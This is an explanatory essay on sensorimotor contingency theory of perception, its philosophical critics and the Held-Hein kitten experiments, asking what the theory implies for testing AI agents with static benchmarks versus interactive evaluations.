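# Sensorimotor contingency theory and whether an AI agent's competence can be understood without its interaction with an environment

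## What does the sensorimotor theory of perception say?

Sensorimotor contingency theory holds that seeing, hearing and touching are skilled activities that an organism carries out with its surroundings. The psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë gave the theory its standard form in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Their central claim is that seeing is a way of acting. The more usual view is that seeing consists of having an internal picture, which the brain builds from information the eyes deliver.

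The article is about people and animals and uses machines mostly as illustrations, but it bears on a practical question about artificial intelligence. Developers often measure what an AI system can do by giving it a list of questions and marking the answers. Many of these systems now work by acting. They run a program, look at the result and decide what to run next. If skill consists in dealing with surroundings that respond, a list of questions could be a poor way to measure it. Whether that follows depends a good deal on the details of O'Regan and Noë's claims, and some of those details suggest that it doesn't.

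### Why a picture in the head does not explain seeing

In parts of the visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on the retina, so activity there forms a rough, picture-like map of the scene. O'Regan and Noë accept this, but they ask why activity in such a map should come with an experience of seeing.

They argue that adding a further ingredient does not help. Several neuroscientists had proposed that consciousness goes along with groups of neurons firing in rhythm, at between 40 and 70 cycles per second. Even if this rhythm were present whenever someone was conscious of something and absent otherwise, we would still have to ask what makes it special, since nature is full of oscillations that nobody takes to be conscious. That returns us to the original question.

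Another question is why seeing feels different from hearing, since signals from the eye and the ear both reach the brain as nerve impulses, and nothing in an impulse marks it as visual. In 1838 the physiologist Johannes Müller answered that each nerve pathway has its own "specific energy". O'Regan and Noë think most scientists still hold some version of this view, in which sights feel like sights because the signals travel from the retina to the visual cortex. But this only identifies the pathway, without explaining what about it makes the difference.

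Similarities within one sense raise the same problem. Red looks more like pink than like black, and red and pink excite the colour-sensitive cells of the retina in nearly the same proportions. But if nerve activity is an arbitrary code, this does not by itself explain why they look alike, because similar code words need not have similar meanings.

O'Regan and Noë propose to stop hunting for the missing ingredient and to describe what perceivers do. (They also argue that no brain state is enough by itself to produce an experience, which is a stronger and more disputed claim.)

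### Sensorimotor contingencies

Suppose a team of engineers is steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic by remote control. A sea monster mixes up the connections in the cable, so the lights and dials on the control panel no longer make sense and the levers no longer do what they used to do. The engineers can't learn the new connections just by looking at the panel, but they can try the controls one at a time and watch how the panel changes. If one lever makes a whole bank of readings shift together, it probably turns the vessel. From the pattern of such changes, they can work out which controls move what and which lights belong to which sensors.

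According to O'Regan and Noë, the brain is in much the same position. Nerve fibres carry no labels, but they differ in how their signals change when the body moves. O'Regan and Noë use the term "sensorimotor contingencies" for the lawful ways in which an agent's sensory input changes as a result of what it does. O'Regan and Degenaar give the example of a sponge, whose softness consists in the fact that it squishes when you press it.

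Vision has its own set of these laws. When you turn your eyes, the image slides across the retina and distorts by an amount that depends on the size of the movement and the curve of the eyeball. The image expands when you walk forward, contracts when you walk backward, and goes blank when you blink. Blinking doesn't affect a sound, but turning your head changes the delay between its arrival at one ear and at the other, and walking towards the source makes it louder without changing its pitch. For O'Regan and Noë, the difference between seeing and hearing just is this difference in laws. Seeing and hearing need no extra "essence" to explain why they feel different, any more than riding a horse and riding a motorcycle do.

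Their most careful example is a straight line, which they assume is infinitely long for simplicity. When you look directly at the line, its image falls along a great arc on the inside of the eye. When you move your gaze up, off the line, the image falls on a different arc, which would be curved if you flattened the retina. The activity in the cortex changes even more drastically, from a fat band that tapers at the ends to a thin banana shape, because the retina samples the scene much more coarsely away from its centre. Anyone who believes in internal pictures has to suppose that the brain somehow corrects for all this so that the line still looks straight.

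If you move your gaze along the line instead, every receptor that had a bit of the line on it before still has a bit of the line on it afterwards, so the pattern of stimulation doesn't change. This would be true whatever the wiring, even if the optic nerve were scrambled or the retina were corrugated so that the line's image came out wiggly. The brain could therefore detect straightness without having anything straight inside it.

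The laws in this example come from two sources. What happens when your gaze leaves the line depends largely on the eye, which is round and samples unevenly, while what happens when your gaze follows the line depends on the line itself. O'Regan and Noë therefore separate the contingencies fixed by the sense organ, which make an experience visual, from those fixed by the object, which let you tell a coin from a ball. People with ordinary sight are so used to the object's laws that they no longer notice them, but one patient, born blind with cataracts and given sight by surgery, was astonished that a round coin changed shape so much when it turned. For O'Regan and Noë, the coin's visual shape is the whole set of such potential distortions. They admit that the division between organ and object is somewhat artificial. For example, you see only one side of a thing at a time both because eyes work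 from a distance and because things have sides.

A device that the French researcher Charles Lenay studied reduces all this to almost nothing. A blindfolded person wears a single light sensor on a finger and hears a beep whenever it points straight at a lamp. That is the entire sensory input, yet by moving around people can find out how far away the lamp is. O'Regan and Noë reproduce the geometry for a sensor on the forearm. Let *a* be the angle between the upper arm and the torso, *b* the angle between the forearm and the upper arm, and *L* the distance to the lamp in arm's lengths. While the sensor stays on the lamp, the angles obey

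L = sin a − cos a · tan(a + b).

Suppose a user starts with the upper arm against the torso and raises it by 30 degrees. To keep the beep going, the user has to change the angle at the elbow by 15 degrees if the lamp is one arm's length away, and by about 27 degrees if it is two arm's lengths away. The beep is identical in both cases, so the user can't judge distance from a single beep, only from how the beeping depends on the movement. Users soon say that they no longer notice the beeps and instead sense an object in front of them, even when the device is silent.

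### Mastery and its conditions

O'Regan and Noë argue that a perceiver must be able to exploit sensorimotor laws, an ability they call mastery. They explain it with a missile chasing an enemy aircraft. When the missile turns left, the image of the target moves right in its sights, and when the missile slows down, the image shrinks. A working guidance system has mastered these changes in the sense that it adjusts to them and stays on the target. If the guidance system breaks but the camera keeps running, the missile still registers the same images but no longer has mastery, because it cannot make proper use of them.

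They add that mastery only makes sense relative to what a system is for and where it normally operates, which matters a lot for machines. If the same guidance system were put in a funfair ride, its job might call for scary lunges that would be disastrous in a missile, so mastery would mean being tuned to different laws. They say that even the broken system has a sort of "ineffectual mastery". It follows that the question of whether a system has mastery has no answer until someone specifies its job and setting.

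The knowledge involved is practical, like knowing how to tie your shoelaces without being able to describe what your fingers do. Nobody can list all the ways a curved surface will appear to deform as you move past it, but people quickly notice when the laws fail. New glasses, for example, make the world seem to distort for a while whenever the head moves, and a fish tank has a similar effect.

To see something, a person must also be using this know-how at that moment. People learn the contingencies of many things over a lifetime, and nearly all of that knowledge is latent at any given time. A guidance system might likewise store programs for following several types of aircraft. O'Regan and Noë write that such a system has mastery of all of them but uses only the one that suits the plane in front of it.

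Several commentators thought the theory implied that exercising mastery of sensorimotor contingencies requires movement. They objected that people can see while paralysed, or see a picture flashed too briefly for the eyes to move. O'Regan and Noë answered that what counts is knowing how the input would change if one moved. O'Regan and Degenaar later used "not action, but potential action" as a heading. Requiring only this knowledge makes the theory much more believable, but also harder to test, since a motionless observer who sees perfectly is no longer a counterexample.

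Some evidence suggests that vision suffers when movement is impossible. O'Regan and Tatjana Nazir asked people to learn to tell apart three unfamiliar symbols that resembled Chinese characters. They could look at the middle of a symbol for as long as they liked, but the computer removed it as soon as their eyes moved. Learning took hundreds of trials, and afterwards people often failed to recognise the symbols when these appeared as little as half a degree from where on the retina they had learned them. People can still spot something familiar, such as an animal in a photograph, without moving their eyes. O'Regan and Noë suspect that they do this by picking out a few telltale features. That may be right, but the symbol experiment is better evidence about learning to see something new than about seeing in general.

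The last condition concerns awareness. A driver deep in conversation can steer and brake well without noticing that the car ahead is red. O'Regan and Noë say that, as far as the redness is concerned, this driver is no different from an automatic pilot. The driver becomes aware of the colour by using it in thinking, planning or talking, for example by mentioning it or basing a decision on it. Awareness comes in degrees. In a note, they apply the same standard to machines, which they say are aware precisely to the extent that they can plan and behave rationally. In 2001 they thought machines could do this only to a limited extent, but they would have attributed more awareness to a chess computer that lost on purpose to avoid upsetting a child.

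### Looking things up in the world

According to O'Regan and Noë, the whole scene seems to be there at once because you can see any part of it by moving your eyes, not because you have a picture of it. When you check whether you can see the corner of the room, you look at it and therefore see it. Similarly, a refrigerator light seems to be always on because it is on whenever you open the door to check. On this view, the world serves as an outside memory, and the brain looks up details when it needs them instead of storing a copy.

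Experiments on "change blindness" fit this idea. Researchers alternate two versions of a photograph in which a large object moves, changes colour or disappears. The change normally draws attention. But if the whole image flickers briefly at the moment of the change, many people have great difficulty finding it, sometimes while looking straight at it. In a companion paper, *What it is like to see* (2001), O'Regan and Noë list the effect as a prediction of their theory.

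In one of the published commentaries, the psychologists Brian Scholl and Daniel Simons argued that these experiments give the theory very little support. People might store both versions of the photograph in detail and simply fail to compare them. Even if the brain does leave the details outside, they argued, that has no obvious connection with sensorimotor contingencies, so one could accept the outside memory and reject the rest of the theory. O'Regan and Noë conceded that other explanations are possible, but replied that the idea of an outside memory had led to the experiments, and that their approach connects many findings that otherwise have little to do with each other. That is a decent reason to pursue a research programme, but it doesn't amount to a test of the theory. They had been open about this in the article, where they call the theory a general framework that nobody can verify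 directly and compare it to Faraday's idea of a field of force.

### From experience to competence

The sensorimotor theory is about perceptual experience. O'Regan and Noë wanted to explain why there is something it is like to see, and why it differs from what it is like to hear. Degenaar and O'Regan (2015), in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, still call it a theory of perceptual consciousness. O'Regan, in *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*, divides it into a part about the quality of sensations and a part about whether someone consciously experiences them. Neither part explains competence, so applying the theory to the competence of an AI system extends it and needs separate arguments.

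In the 2001 exchange, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio brought up a robot that plays table tennis, learns the contingencies of its own camera and body, and uses them to win. They objected that such a robot surely does not have even a modest visual experience. O'Regan and Noë agreed, replying that the robot was far too simple and lacked the background of thoughts, intentions and language that would make talk of experience sensible. They did not deny that it had mastered some contingencies, though they noted that its mastery was presumably pretty simple compared with an animal's. So a system can master contingencies without having experience, and mastery is the part of the theory that looks like competence.

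For O'Regan and Noë, experience is an activity of exploring the environment, so it requires an environment. Mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, however, can be latent. They never suggest that the missile in their example loses its stored programs when it is sitting in a warehouse. Their account of experience therefore doesn't by itself show that an AI system has no competence apart from its surroundings.

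### Some terms for testing AI agents

A researcher could test a language model (a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) on programming in two ways. The researcher could show it a ten-line function and ask what number the function returns for a certain input. The answer, 7, is fixed before the model starts. Or the researcher could give the model access to a live repository, where a software project's files are kept, and ask it to repair the code so that a failing automatic check passes.

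A set of questions like the one about the function is a static benchmark, a test whose inputs are fixed in advance. If the model gets question 12 wrong, question 13 stays the same. The repair job is an interactive evaluation, in which the system's actions change what it is shown next. The model opens a file, changes a line and runs the checks. A different check now fails, and the model sees the new error message only because of its edit.

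In the repair job, the model works as an agent, an AI system that takes actions, receives their results as new input and acts again. Wolfe's simplest definition of an agent, in *Agent Evaluation*, is a language model that uses tools on its own, in a loop. The AI developer Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that the abilities that make agents useful also make them harder to evaluate.

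A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a format for its observations. When the model writes a command to run checks, the harness runs them and returns the output. If the harness cuts off every error message after fifty lines, the same command returns less information. A harness is a little like a sense organ, since it helps to determine how the input changes when the agent acts.

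Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. An agent capable of the repair may fail today because the one line it needed was the fifty-first. It may also guess the number 7 correctly.

A disposition is what a system would do, or tend to do, under certain conditions. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives examples of what to check in a coding agent. One is whether the agent asks a question or guesses when the instructions leave something out. Another is whether, after changing a build file, which controls how the software is put together, it runs the validator before declaring the job complete. An agent may be able to run the validator but tend to skip it, even though the same model may well answer yes when asked in writing whether a careful programmer would run it.

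## Why do O'Regan and Noë say that the brain alone cannot explain seeing?

Much research on vision assumes that every visual experience has some brain activity that is enough to produce it. O'Regan and Noë reject this idea, called neural sufficiency, although they agree that nobody could see without a brain. Their case relies on comparisons with a dancer, a car and an imaginary monkey. These comparisons support different conclusions, some much easier to defend than others.

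### The dancer, the engine and the projection room

When you dance with a partner, your brain keeps you listening and moving in time, but the dancing also includes your partner's movements and how they shift your weight, unbalance you and make you rebound. Someone who knew everything about your brain and your posture still wouldn't know which dance you were doing, because the same posture occurs in many dances.

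Similarly, a car stuck in a swamp or hanging from a magnet is not driving, even if its engine is running perfectly well.

O'Regan and Noë discuss experiments in which Nikos Logothetis and colleagues showed each of a monkey's eyes a different picture, such as a face and a horizontal bar. A viewer then sees one picture for a few seconds and then the other, although the input to the eyes stays the same. In two of the brain areas tested, the activity of about 90% of the neurons changed with what the monkey perceived. Many researchers hope that such findings will lead them to the source of visual experience. O'Regan and Noë imagine the best possible result, a tiny projection room in the monkey's pineal gland with a screen that always shows exactly what the monkey sees. They argue that we would still have no idea how the picture on the screen enables the monkey to see.

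The argument can be set out like this:

1. Seeing is a skilled activity of exploring the surroundings.
2. Such an activity includes what the surroundings do in response, as dancing includes the partner's movements.
3. The same brain activity could occur while the surroundings respond differently or not at all, as the same engine could run on a road or in a swamp.
4. So brain activity alone does not settle whether someone is seeing, or what the experience is like.
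5. Even brain activity that matched experience perfectly would not explain it, as the projection room shows.

The point about the projection room stands on its own. Someone could accept it and still think that experience happens entirely in the head.

The rest of the argument depends on the claim that seeing is an activity. In one sense, seeing obviously requires surroundings, since you can't see a tomato that isn't there. O'Regan and Noë write that if the input failed to change in the right way when you moved your eyes, you wouldn't be seeing the object and might be hallucinating it. But a hallucination is an experience too, so the comparison with the car still allows a critic to say that driving corresponds to seeing a real tomato and the running engine corresponds to having the experience.

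O'Regan and Noë also concede that neuroscience has to explain the skills used in seeing. They compare seeing to driving a Porsche. They think there is no single feeling of driving one, only the way the car accelerates when you press the pedal, the way it takes a corner and so on. So nobody needs to find the neural cause of such a feeling, but they say the neural basis of the driver's skills does need explaining. This is a significant concession, because their theory explains experience in terms of skills.

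### Three different claims

O'Regan and Noë claim that a brain state does not by itself explain an experience. They also claim that the same brain state could go with different experiences, and that an experience consists partly of interaction with the surroundings.

These are easy to confuse. A brain state might determine an experience without explaining it. Similarly, the positions and speeds of all the cars on a motorway determine whether there is a traffic jam, but a list of them would explain poorly why the jam formed. A brain state might also fail to determine an experience for reasons unrelated to the surroundings, for example because the rest of the body contributes something. But if interaction with the surroundings is part of experience, the brain can't be enough for experience by itself.

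### Does a brain state explain an experience?

As the projection room suggests, O'Regan and Noë's argument here is fairly strong, but their own account may be open to the same complaint. In *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, a review of Noë's book *Action in Perception*, Prinz (2006) grants that neuroscience can't explain why brain activity feels like anything. But he argues that adding parts of the environment doesn't help, since it is just as hard to understand why a brain together with its surroundings should feel like anything.

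O'Regan and Noë would answer that they aren't offering a new way to generate feelings, because there is nothing extra to generate. In a written debate with the philosopher Ned Block, *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (O'Regan and Block, 2012), O'Regan adds that it is easier to connect descriptions of interaction with descriptions of experience. He argues, for example, that a sponge's softness is easier to understand from the way it squishes than from a list of active neurons. Block replied that this example is too easy, because the dictionary already defines "soft" as yielding to touch. Red, he said, has no standard activity that goes with it, except perhaps stopping at a traffic light.

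O'Regan does have a proposal about red. A red surface still looks red when you carry it from a white room into a blue one, although the light reaching your eye changes drastically. O'Regan and Degenaar, in *What is the brain doing in the sensorimotor theory?*, describe earlier work by David Philipona and O'Regan on what stays the same. Let *u* stand for the responses of the eye's three types of colour receptor to the light falling on the surface, and *v* for their responses to the light coming off it. The two are related by

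v = A u,

where *A* is a table of nine numbers, three by three, that differs from colour to colour. To identify a surface as red, the brain doesn't have to predict what will happen in every kind of light. It only has to check that the changes fit the table for red.

This is a good account of how a colour can stay constant, but the equation has no term for the perceiver's movements. It would apply equally if you sat still while someone else changed the lamps. Prinz makes the same objection about shape. Noë explains how a tilted penny can look round by our knowledge of how it would look if we moved around it, but Prinz points out that we could learn this by sitting still while the penny turned. The laws of how input changes may therefore explain something about colour and shape, but that wouldn't show that the perceiver's own action does.

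### Could one brain state go with two experiences?

O'Regan and Noë say that it could, just as one posture can belong to two dances. Ideally, a test would keep someone's brain exactly the same while changing the surroundings, and then find out whether the experience had changed. Nobody has done this, and Prinz complains that Noë doesn't even offer an argument of this form. (In some simulated agents, identical neural activity yields different behaviour, but that isn't the same as a different experience.)

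Most of the evidence comes from the opposite case, in which the brain changes and the surroundings stay the same. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated the brains of awake patients. According to Prinz, some of them vividly experienced songs, conversations and views from childhood windows. Noë had played down such experiments, saying that they produced only simple sensations like flashes of light. He also repeated the comparison of the brain to an engine, which is enough for driving only in the right conditions, and suggested that the scientist and his electrode might be part of what produces the experience. Prinz answers that the same scientist produced different experiences by stimulating different places, so the difference must come from the brain.

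I think Prinz is right about the difference, but Penfield's patients had bodies and had spent their lives looking at things. The experiments suggest that a person can have a rich experience without any matching interaction at that moment, but they don't show that a brain could have one without a body or a past.

Dreams raise the same problem. Noë accepts that some experiences, such as dreams, may depend on the brain alone, but he thinks that ordinary seeing is different. Prinz sees no good reason to treat them differently. Dreams have incoherent plots, but their colours and shapes are often just like those of waking life, and people can be very active in them. If the brain is enough for seeing a tomato in a dream, he asks, why isn't it enough for seeing a real one? One possible answer draws on Vernazzani's *The Structure of Sensorimotor Explanation*, which classes the theory as a form of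 disjunctivism, the view that genuine perceptions differ in kind from hallucinations. Similarly, a real banknote differs from a perfect forgery because of where it came from, even if nobody can tell them apart. But this answer defends the claim that seeing takes more than the brain by giving up that claim about how things seem to the person, which is what most people mean by experience here.

Block pressed O'Regan to name one sensorimotor law that seeing red, imagining red and dreaming of red have in common. He also asks the reader to picture a capital D, rotate it a quarter-turn anticlockwise and put it on top of a J to form an umbrella. Block says that his own image of the umbrella includes no light source and no information about what would happen if he moved his head.

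O'Regan had a better explanation of afterimages. If you stare at a red rectangle and then look at white paper, you see a green rectangle that seems to grow as you move the paper away. He said that it looks like a real surface because much of the input is similar to the input from one, and that it looks odd because it breaks some of the usual sensorimotor laws. But he explained dreams and vivid imagery by appealing to brain activity similar to that of normal seeing, and Block replied that this was the theory Block himself held.

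Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, defend the importance of the body in another way. Philosophers often imagine a brain kept alive in a vat while a computer feeds it the right signals, and Thompson and Cosmelli ask what such a vat would have to do. It would need something like a bloodstream to deliver oxygen and glucose and remove waste. The supply would have to change from place to place and moment to moment, because active neurons need more. Since the brain produces much of its activity by itself, the vat would also have to respond to the brain while the brain helped to regulate the vat. They conclude that a working vat would be a substitute body.

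This is a good reason not to think of the brain as a device that would keep running if unplugged, but it has little to do with seeing in particular. A substitute bloodstream keeps a brain alive whether or not there is a tomato in front of it. Block also replies to those who say that the computer and vat would count as a body and a world. He argues that the same history of stimulation could in principle happen by chance, without any computer, and he thinks the brain would still have the same experiences. This is absurdly unlikely, but he uses the case to find out what a theory implies.

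### A cause of experience or a part of it?

Interaction with the world could be necessary for seeing without being part of the experience. Byrne (2007), in *Topics in the Philosophy of Mind*, illustrates the difference with two things consciousness needs. Blood flow to the brain is a cause that sustains consciousness, while activity in the upper brainstem is a much more plausible candidate for part of what being conscious is.

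Block objects that Noë has confused these two relations. Block thinks that everything an experience needs, other than brain activity, matters only because it affects brain activity. In his view, moving your eyes changes what you see only because it changes what happens in your brain, and if the same brain activity arose in another way, you would have the same experience.

Images held perfectly still on the retina soon disappear, and Noë takes this as a sign that seeing requires movement. Prinz answers by comparing movement's role in seeing to its role in a motion-sensitive light, which shines when and only when something moves, though its brightness isn't made of movement. He adds that people do see the still images at first, and that the visual system probably ignores anything that moves with the eye because it is likely to be dust or a blood vessel.

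Prinz treats adaptation to glasses that swap left and right in the same way. People who wear them reach the wrong way at first and later manage well. Noë thinks that their visual experience changes as they learn new movements. Prinz suspects that they just learn to reach left for things that look as if they are on the right, much as people learn to comb their hair in a mirror. Even if their experience does change, learning to move differently may only have caused the change, without being part of the experience. Watching a speaker's lips can alter the sound that people hear, but this does not show that seeing is part of hearing.

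The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object more generally that a process doesn't include something outside it just because it depends on that thing, even through constant two-way interaction. Their book *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008) applies this to thinking in general. *Showtime at the Cartesian Theater?*, an article defending the view that perception can extend beyond the brain, counts this as a strong objection, along with those of Block and Prinz.

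This argument is strong against anyone who argues from dependence alone. But it shows only that evidence of dependence can't settle the matter, not that experience is in the head. Thompson and Cosmelli also think that Block has misread the theory, which they take to be about explanation. In their view, if we take perceiving to be a relationship with the world, it makes little sense to describe its mechanisms without the body and the world. That is reasonable, but it assumes a view of perceiving that Block would reject. The comparison with dancing has the same weakness, because partner dancing includes a partner by definition, whereas the two sides disagree about whether the world is part of an experience.

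### What potential action costs the theory

Prinz develops the objection that paralysed people can see. He says that spinal cord injuries, paralysis of the eye muscles, and damage to several brain areas that control movement do not stop people from perceiving. He also cites a study of young children with muscle atrophy, who could hardly move but understood visual space as well as other children.

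The reply is again that mastery requires only potential action. O'Regan and Degenaar compare perceivers to a jeweller, who holds still while soldering a ring, and to a dancer, who may pause for a moment and still be dancing. O'Regan and Noë had already made a similar point about their guided missile, which is still tracking a target that has dropped out of view if the missile can turn and find the target again. In the same way, you keep seeing an object while your eyes jump between points, although the jump smears the image.

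For someone with permanent paralysis, "potential action" has to mean being prepared for the changes that movement would bring, since the person can't move. This deals with the counterexample, but it moves much of the explanation into the perceiver. Suppose two people look at the same plate without moving. One has looked at plates all her life, while the other gained his sight through surgery that morning. O'Regan and Noë could say that the plate looks round to her because she has mastered how its outline changes with movement, and that he hasn't mastered this yet. But since the plate is the same and neither person is moving, the difference between them must lie in their present state, and their different histories explain how it arose.

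The 2001 article already contains this tension. O'Regan and Noë write that seeing is "constituted by the brain's present attunement" to the changes that an action would produce. Shortly afterwards, they write that "The experience lies in the doing." A motionless person has the attunement, but it is much less clear what that person is doing.

Noë and O'Regan later disagreed about this. Vernazzani points out that Noë continued to say that perceiving is action, while O'Regan said that it requires past action and the potential for future action. In a debate with O'Regan, Block asked about a brain in a vat that happened to be in exactly the same state as the brain of someone seeing red. O'Regan agreed that it would experience red, provided that the vat gave it a perfect illusion of real surroundings and that the brain had encoded the person's past. But he insisted that the interaction, not the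 brain state, "is" the experiencing, and set the vat aside as a pathological case.

Block had called an earlier reply of this kind a disguised capitulation. As far as determination is concerned, I think he is right. If the brain in the vat has the experience, then the experience doesn't require real interaction with red things, and neural sufficiency looks much more plausible than O'Regan and Noë claimed in 2001. Their claim about explanation can survive, though. A key hanging on a hook has the same shape whether or not its lock still exists, but you can't explain why the key has that shape without mentioning the lock. The brain's attunement might be like this, a present state that we can understand only by knowing which interactions it is for. (People who study the internals of AI models face a similar question.)

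### How much sensorimotor detail matters?

Andy Clark (2002), in *Is Seeing All It Seems?*, likes the idea that seeing involves skilled contact with the world, but thinks that O'Regan and Noë tie experience too closely to low-level details of eyes and movements, a mistake he calls "sensorimotor chauvinism". If exactly how the image shifts during an eye movement is part of what seeing is like, then a creature whose eyes worked slightly differently would have to experience the world differently, even if it noticed, knew and did all the same things. Noë seems to accept much of this consequence, since he writes that a creature must have a body like ours to perceive like us.

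Clark's alternative relies on the hypothesis that the brain has one visual system for guiding movement and another for conscious sight. On his account, conscious seeing is mainly for knowing and reasoning about the world, so fine details of movement affect it only indirectly. He thinks this fits an odd result from experiments by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who briefly showed an unexpected item to people who were judging which arm of a cross was longer. When the item appeared where they were looking, 75% missed it, but people tended to spot their own names or a smiling face.

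An experiment by Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy, which Block used against O'Regan, also supports Clark. People reached for rectangular blocks placed 5 to 70 degrees from where they were looking. They adjusted their grip about equally well across this range, although conscious discrimination at 70 degrees is about a tenth as good as at 5 degrees. So some of the laws that guide the hand seem to make little difference to conscious sight. O'Regan answered that every law counts if the brain is attuned to it and it affects behaviour. For him, being able to pick up a block at the edge of vision is part of what seeing it there is like. This makes his position consistent, but it strengthens Clark's complaint, because almost any small difference in how a body uses its eyes could then count as a difference in experience.

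Clark later became more sceptical. According to Hanna's summary in *Minding the Body*, Clark concluded that the arguments for extending conscious experience beyond the head fall short of proof, and that its machinery is therefore probably all in the brain or the central nervous system.

### Does knowledge bring representation back in?

O'Regan and Noë wanted to explain seeing without internal pictures. But they say that perceivers know how their input would change, and this knowledge may be an internal representation, meaning something in the brain that stands for facts about the world. Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, shares their general aim but worries that they have undermined it. O'Regan and Noë call the knowledge practical, yet they also describe the brain as judging whether an object is stationary or having to assume that a person is hallucinating. In these descriptions, the brain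 seems to hold beliefs and draw conclusions from them.

Hutto thinks that O'Regan and Noë should drop the idea that the brain masters laws at all. A falling rock obeys the law of gravity without having mastered it, and physicists use the law only to describe how rocks fall. Lungs don't know how to breathe either. When they fail, we attribute the failure to a fault or abnormal conditions rather than a lack of knowledge. In his view, we can still say that the character of an experience depends on how our senses respond to objects, with the laws just describing these responses.

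O'Regan and Degenaar reject representations too, but keep the idea of mastery. There may well be infinitely many possible movements, so the brain can't store a list of them all and their results. It needs only mechanisms that can test whether a law applies. They quote the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who wrote that someone looking at a thimble is ready to anticipate how it will look from elsewhere, but need not actually anticipate it. They also reject the objection that the brain must at least store the table of numbers for red. In their view, the table describes the interaction, and the neural processes make this interaction possible without describing it.

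This is plausible up to a point. A cyclist leans into a bend at an angle that physicists can calculate, but no part of the cyclist has to calculate it. Still, a mechanism that can test for red must differ in some way from one that can test for green. Whether that difference counts as a "representation" depends partly on how one defines the word, and O'Regan himself wrote in 2011 that the brain must somehow represent information from the outside world.

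Hutto's proposal avoids this difficulty, but it makes the motionless perceiver harder to understand. If the laws only describe what happens as someone moves, they don't describe a person who is lying still. To say she still has mastery, we have to suppose that something in her is already prepared for the changes movement would bring, whether or not we call it knowledge.

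## Must a skill be learned by acting, and does that decide how it should be tested?

According to O'Regan and Noë, a person who can't move can still see, provided she once had some control over what she saw. This condition requires past action rather than present action. It also raises the question, which they left open, of how anyone masters sensorimotor contingencies in the first place.

In *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach*, Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues (2014) point out that the theory had no account of learning and that it faces an old puzzle. If you need to understand something to perceive it, how could you learn to perceive something you don't yet understand? They answer, following the psychologist Jean Piaget, that learners extend skills they already have. A baby who can feed at the breast tries the same movements on a bottle, finds that they don't quite work,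 and adjusts them until they do, so on this account learning depends on trying things and getting them wrong.

That claim is about how someone gets a skill, and it is easily confused with a claim about how to test for one. Someone who can ride a bicycle almost certainly learned by riding, and she can't ride without a bicycle, but you can find out whether she can ride by asking her sister. By contrast, someone can learn a card trick from a book, but you would want to see him do it before you believed he could.

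Interaction might be necessary for acquiring a skill, for exercising it, or for assessing whether someone has it. An argument about how to test AI systems depends on the claim about assessment, but most experiments cited in favour of the sensorimotor theory are about acquiring or exercising a skill.

The theory doesn't strictly require learning by acting, either. In *Precis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) writes that the ability to perceive is constituted by having sensorimotor knowledge. An animal born with that knowledge would therefore be able to perceive. Whether real animals have to move around to acquire it is an empirical question.

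### The kittens in the carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked and pulled the other around, so both got much the same view. Bermejo (2020) reports that the kittens spent three hours a day like this for eight weeks. Held and Hein tested them on a visual cliff, where a sheet of glass covers a shallow step on one side and what looks like a long drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had ridden showed no sign of it.

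Psychologists call this a yoked design. Two subjects receive the same input, but only one of them causes it. If Held and Hein had compared a walking kitten with a kitten in a box, the walker might have done better just because it had seen more. The yoke is meant to remove that explanation. Both kittens could move their legs, but only the walker's leg movements had anything to do with how the view changed, so a later difference between the two should come from that connection. (Researchers have made a loosely similar comparison with language models, giving them the same content in one message or spread over many turns.)

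O'Regan and Noë say that their approach predicted the result. Since the experiment is 38 years older than the theory, it would be fairer to say that the theory fits the result.

The riding kittens might have seen depth well but become timid or used to doing nothing. Hein and colleagues tested this in 1970 by having kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. When the kittens later used the walking eye, they coped with the cliff and stretched out their paws towards an approaching surface, but they failed both tests with the riding eye. A timid kitten should be timid with either eye, so this is good evidence that timidity doesn't explain the failures.

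Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the riding kittens had simply been bored. They let some passive kittens watch toy cars race around a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups later told the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, while kittens that had spent a similar time in the light with little to watch did not.

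The kittens that watched toy cars are the more interesting case, because the ones with the go-cart had some control over their movement. Their results suggest that a kitten can learn about depth without walking, but don't show that it can learn without moving, since the kittens watching toy cars could turn their heads and often did.

Walk's result also shows a weakness in the yoked design, which equalises what reaches the senses but not how much attention each subject pays to it. Bermejo describes a study in which blindfolded people practised reaching for a sound. Some explored freely, while others had an experimenter move their arm in a sling. Those who explored freely were more precise afterwards, and the results of those whose arms were moved varied a lot. One person in the second group said she had been practically asleep, while another had followed every movement of his arm with great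 care.

Prinz goes further and doubts that the riding kittens' vision was abnormal at all. When Held and Hein released them, they could walk around and respond to objects, though clumsily, and they recovered quickly. He thinks they saw the cliff as well as the walking kittens did but had no experience of what an edge means for an animal with legs. He also writes that nobody ever replicated the study, which seems too strong given what Hein and colleagues found in 1970. But even if Prinz is right about what the riding kittens saw, they lacked a skill that the walking kittens had, so his objection weakens a theory of experience more than a claim about competence.

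### Goggles and wheelchairs

Held and Hein made a similar comparison with adults, who looked at their own hand through a prism that shifted everything sideways. Some moved the hand themselves, some let an experimenter move it, and some kept it still. To measure the effect, Held and Hein asked them to mark where the corners of a square appeared to be. Only the people who had moved their own hand learned to correct for the shift.

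Held and Bossom got the same result with walking. Among people wearing prisms, those who walked around adapted, and those whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not. Held and Mikaelian then let people drive the wheelchair themselves, but they still didn't adapt. Held concluded that people have to practise the particular behaviour that the prisms disrupt. This result is a problem for the view that people adapt because they act, since the people driving the wheelchairs were acting too.

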